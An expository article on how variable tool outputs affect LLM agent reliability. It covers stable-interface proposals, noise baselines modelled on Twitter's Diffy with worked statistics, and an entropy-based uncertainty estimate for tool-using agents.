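Ding and Wang (2026) of Alibaba argue in *Grounded Scaling* that online services should offer agents an interface with results that stay stable for a stated period, rankings that follow relevance without deliberate shuffling, a limit on response times, and claims that agents can verify independently. If each step succeeds with probability δ, and the steps are independent and allow no retries, a k-step task succeeds with probability at most δᵏ. For a six-step purchase, that limit is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 26% when δ is 0.8.

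The calculation supports making tools correct more strongly than it supports making their outputs repeatable. Ding and Wang define δ as the probability that a step's result is correct, not the probability that it repeats. They acknowledge that a service that always returns the same wrong result has a δ of zero, and that one whose results vary can have a high δ. For example, if a map service alternates between two good lists of supermarkets, the variation does not lower δ for a user who just wants somewhere to shop.

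Deployed tools will still vary, however, and some of that variation is useful to people. Shuffled rankings give shoppers more variety and new sellers a chance to appear, and Ding and Wang accept that removing the shuffling would favour established sellers. They therefore propose stable results for agents only. Even then, stock and prices would change, and services would sometimes fail.

The objection Ding and Wang take most seriously is that better-trained agents will learn to cope with the noise. They promise to withdraw their position if agents complete more than 90% of tasks with at least eight steps on the kind of interface large business platforms offer today. With a δ of 0.9 and no retries, their formula gives a maximum completion rate of 43% for eight-step tasks.

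*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* accepts variation during a run and controls only the result. Before the run, the developer decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions it must meet. In the paper's example, an agent adds a check of bank account numbers to payment software. The agent writes different code in two runs, and both versions are acceptable because they meet all seven conditions. In another run, it uses a library that nobody has approved, and the software rejects the result. The developer keeps a record of each run so that an auditor can see why a result was accepted, but the agent doesn't have to produce the same code again.

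This works when a result is easier to check than to produce, and only for the properties someone thought to list. In the same example, the conditions do not mention lower-case account numbers, so two versions could both meet the conditions even if one allows such numbers and the other rejects them. For a list of shops near San Jose, software could check few properties without already having a list of the shops there.

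### Measuring the noise

If the tool has to stay live, the tester can measure its noise. Twitter's Diffy, released in 2015 for testing new versions of a service, does this by sending each request to one copy of the service with the new code and two copies with the old code. The two old copies run the same code, so differences between their responses measure the noise. For each field in the response, Diffy compares how often the new copy differs from an old one with how often the two old copies differ from each other. It ignores a timestamp that differs every time, because the timestamp differs just as often between the old copies.

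For an agent, repeated identical calls can play the part of the two old copies. Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs of identical calls directly to a search tool, and the outputs differ in 12 pairs. The tester then gives the agent 100 separate pairs of synonymous prompts, and the tool outputs differ in 35. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.058

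or about 6 points. A 95% interval runs from about 12 to 34 points, so the tool's noise is very unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

This formula holds only if no two pairs share a run. Ten runs of one request make 45 pairs, but one unusual run affects nine of them, so they contain much less information than 45 independent pairs.

The 23 points are not the share of faulty pairs, since the disagreement could come from harmless rewording or from the model's own sampling. If noise and the other causes act independently and never cancel out, the other causes affect a share w of the pairs, where

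1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − w) = 0.35

This gives w ≈ 0.26. Noise alone would then explain about nine of the 35 disagreements, but the calculation does not show which nine.

To separate the effect of wording from the model's sampling, the tester can run a second baseline that gives the agent the same prompt twice, so that only the tool and the model can vary. If 20 of 100 such pairs differ, only 15 of the 35 points can be attributed to wording, with an interval of roughly 3 to 27. This 15-point gap is much weaker evidence that wording matters than the 23-point gap.

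Flagging a single request takes more runs. Suppose identical calls for that request differ 12% of the time, and the tester runs several separate pairs of synonymous prompts:

| Rule for a flag | Flagged if only noise is present | Flagged if pairs really differ 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 1 pair differs | 12% | 35% |
| At least 4 of 10 pairs differ | 2.4% | 49% |
| At least 10 of 40 pairs differ | 1.7% | 94% |

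This rule improves with more runs, unlike one that requires every run to agree, but 40 pairs require running the agent 80 times on one request.

Each request also needs its own baseline. An average of 12% could arise if 76% of requests never varied and the other 24% varied half the time. For the varying requests, noise alone would make at least four of ten pairs differ 83% of the time, so the rule with ten pairs would flag about 20% of sound requests instead of 2.4%. The identical calls should be as far apart in time as the runs being compared.

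Subtracting a baseline also hides any tool fault that makes identical calls disagree. If one of the map service's servers ignores the Sunday filter, identical calls will sometimes return different results, and the tester will subtract this fault along with the harmless variation. That is reasonable when testing the agent, but someone testing the tool should inspect the baseline disagreements instead of subtracting them.

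### Tool variation as a warning

A user who receives an answer would like to know if another call to the tool might well have produced a different one. *Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) therefore adds the tool's uncertainty to the model's.

They use x for the user's request, a for the tool call, z for the tool's output and y for the final answer. (In the earlier formulas, x was a tool call and y its output.) H(y|x) is the entropy of the answer given the request. They assume that the tool's output depends only on the call, and that the answer depends on the request and the output but not otherwise on the call. The probability of a whole run is then

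p(a, z, y | x) = p(a|x) × p(z|a) × p(y|z, x)

The entropy of several quantities together is the entropy of one plus the entropy of the rest given that one. Applied to the three factors, this gives

H(a, z, y | x) = H(a|x) + H(z|a) + H(y|z, x)

The same quantity also equals the entropy of the answer plus whatever uncertainty about the call and the output remains once the answer is known:

H(a, z, y | x) = H(y|x) + H(a|x, y) + H(z|a, x, y)

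Setting the two equal and solving for H(y|x) gives

H(y|x) = H(y|z, x) + H(z|a) + H(a|x) − H(a|x, y) − H(z|a, x, y)

The last two terms are hard to estimate, because they require working backwards from an answer to all the calls and outputs that could have led to it. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy drop them under two conditions. If the answer reveals the tool's output, H(z|a, x, y) is close to zero. If the answer says little about which call the agent made, H(a|x) and H(a|x, y) nearly cancel. What remains is the short form

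H(y|x) ≈ H(y|z, x) + H(z|a)

that is, the model's uncertainty about the answer once it has the output, plus the tool's uncertainty about the output.

The map service with two servers shows when this works. It returns ten shops with probability 0.7 and nine with probability 0.3, so H(z|a) is 0.61. Suppose the agent always makes the same call and reports the output faithfully. If the user asks how many grocery shops there are, the answer varies exactly as the output does, and both formulas give 0.61. If the user asks whether there are any, the answer is always yes and its true entropy is zero, but the short form still gives 0.61 because it includes variation in the output that doesn't affect the answer.

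The short form can also miss uncertainty that comes from the agent. Suppose that for the same request, the agent writes "supermarket" in half its runs and "grocery store" in the other half, and the San Jose tool returns ten shops for one term and none for the other. The short form gives zero because the tool is deterministic and the agent reports what it receives. The answer's true entropy is 0.69, because half the runs find shops and half find none.

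Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the short form on questions about iris flowers and diabetes patients that needed a classifier's output, and on yes-or-no questions that needed a Wikipedia passage. They grouped answers by meaning and again used AUROC to measure how well each score predicted wrong answers.

| Task | Model | Short form | Tool entropy alone | Answer entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
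| Flowers | Llama 3 8B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.615 |
| Flowers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Flowers | Mistral 7B | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.667 |
| Diabetes | Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.663 |
| Diabetes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| Diabetes | Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.516 |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3 8B | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.570 |
| Wikipedia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.662 |
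| Wikipedia | Mistral 7B | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.502 |

The short form did best in every row, though often by very little, and the classifier tasks had only 120 test questions each. The gain over the entropy of the answer alone is larger, but much of it comes from the experiment's design. The "classifier" was a table of correct answers with added noise. For half the questions it picked a class at random, and for the other half it nearly always gave the right one, so high tool entropy meant by design that the output was random. With a perfectly faithful model and no errors in the reliable half, tool entropy alone would score about 0.88 on the flowers and 0.83 on diabetes.

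Real tools can behave differently. A clock's output has high entropy because the time keeps changing, but it is right every time. The San Jose map tool returned the same wrong result every time for "grocery store near San Jose", so its entropy was zero.

The method also assumes that the tool's entropy is known. A tester can calculate it for a classifier that reports a probability for each class, but a search engine reports no such probabilities. The tester could instead estimate the entropy from repeated calls, but an estimate from ten calls cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, even if every call returns a different output.

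The noise baseline and the short form can use the same repeated calls. The baseline subtracts the tool's variation to find out whether the agent adds disagreement of its own, while the short form adds that variation to its estimate of how uncertain the answer is. If an agent faithfully reports a medicine's dose from a database that returns 5 mg on some calls and 10 mg on others, the baseline correctly attributes no extra disagreement to the agent, but the patient still needs the short form's warning that the dose is uncertain.
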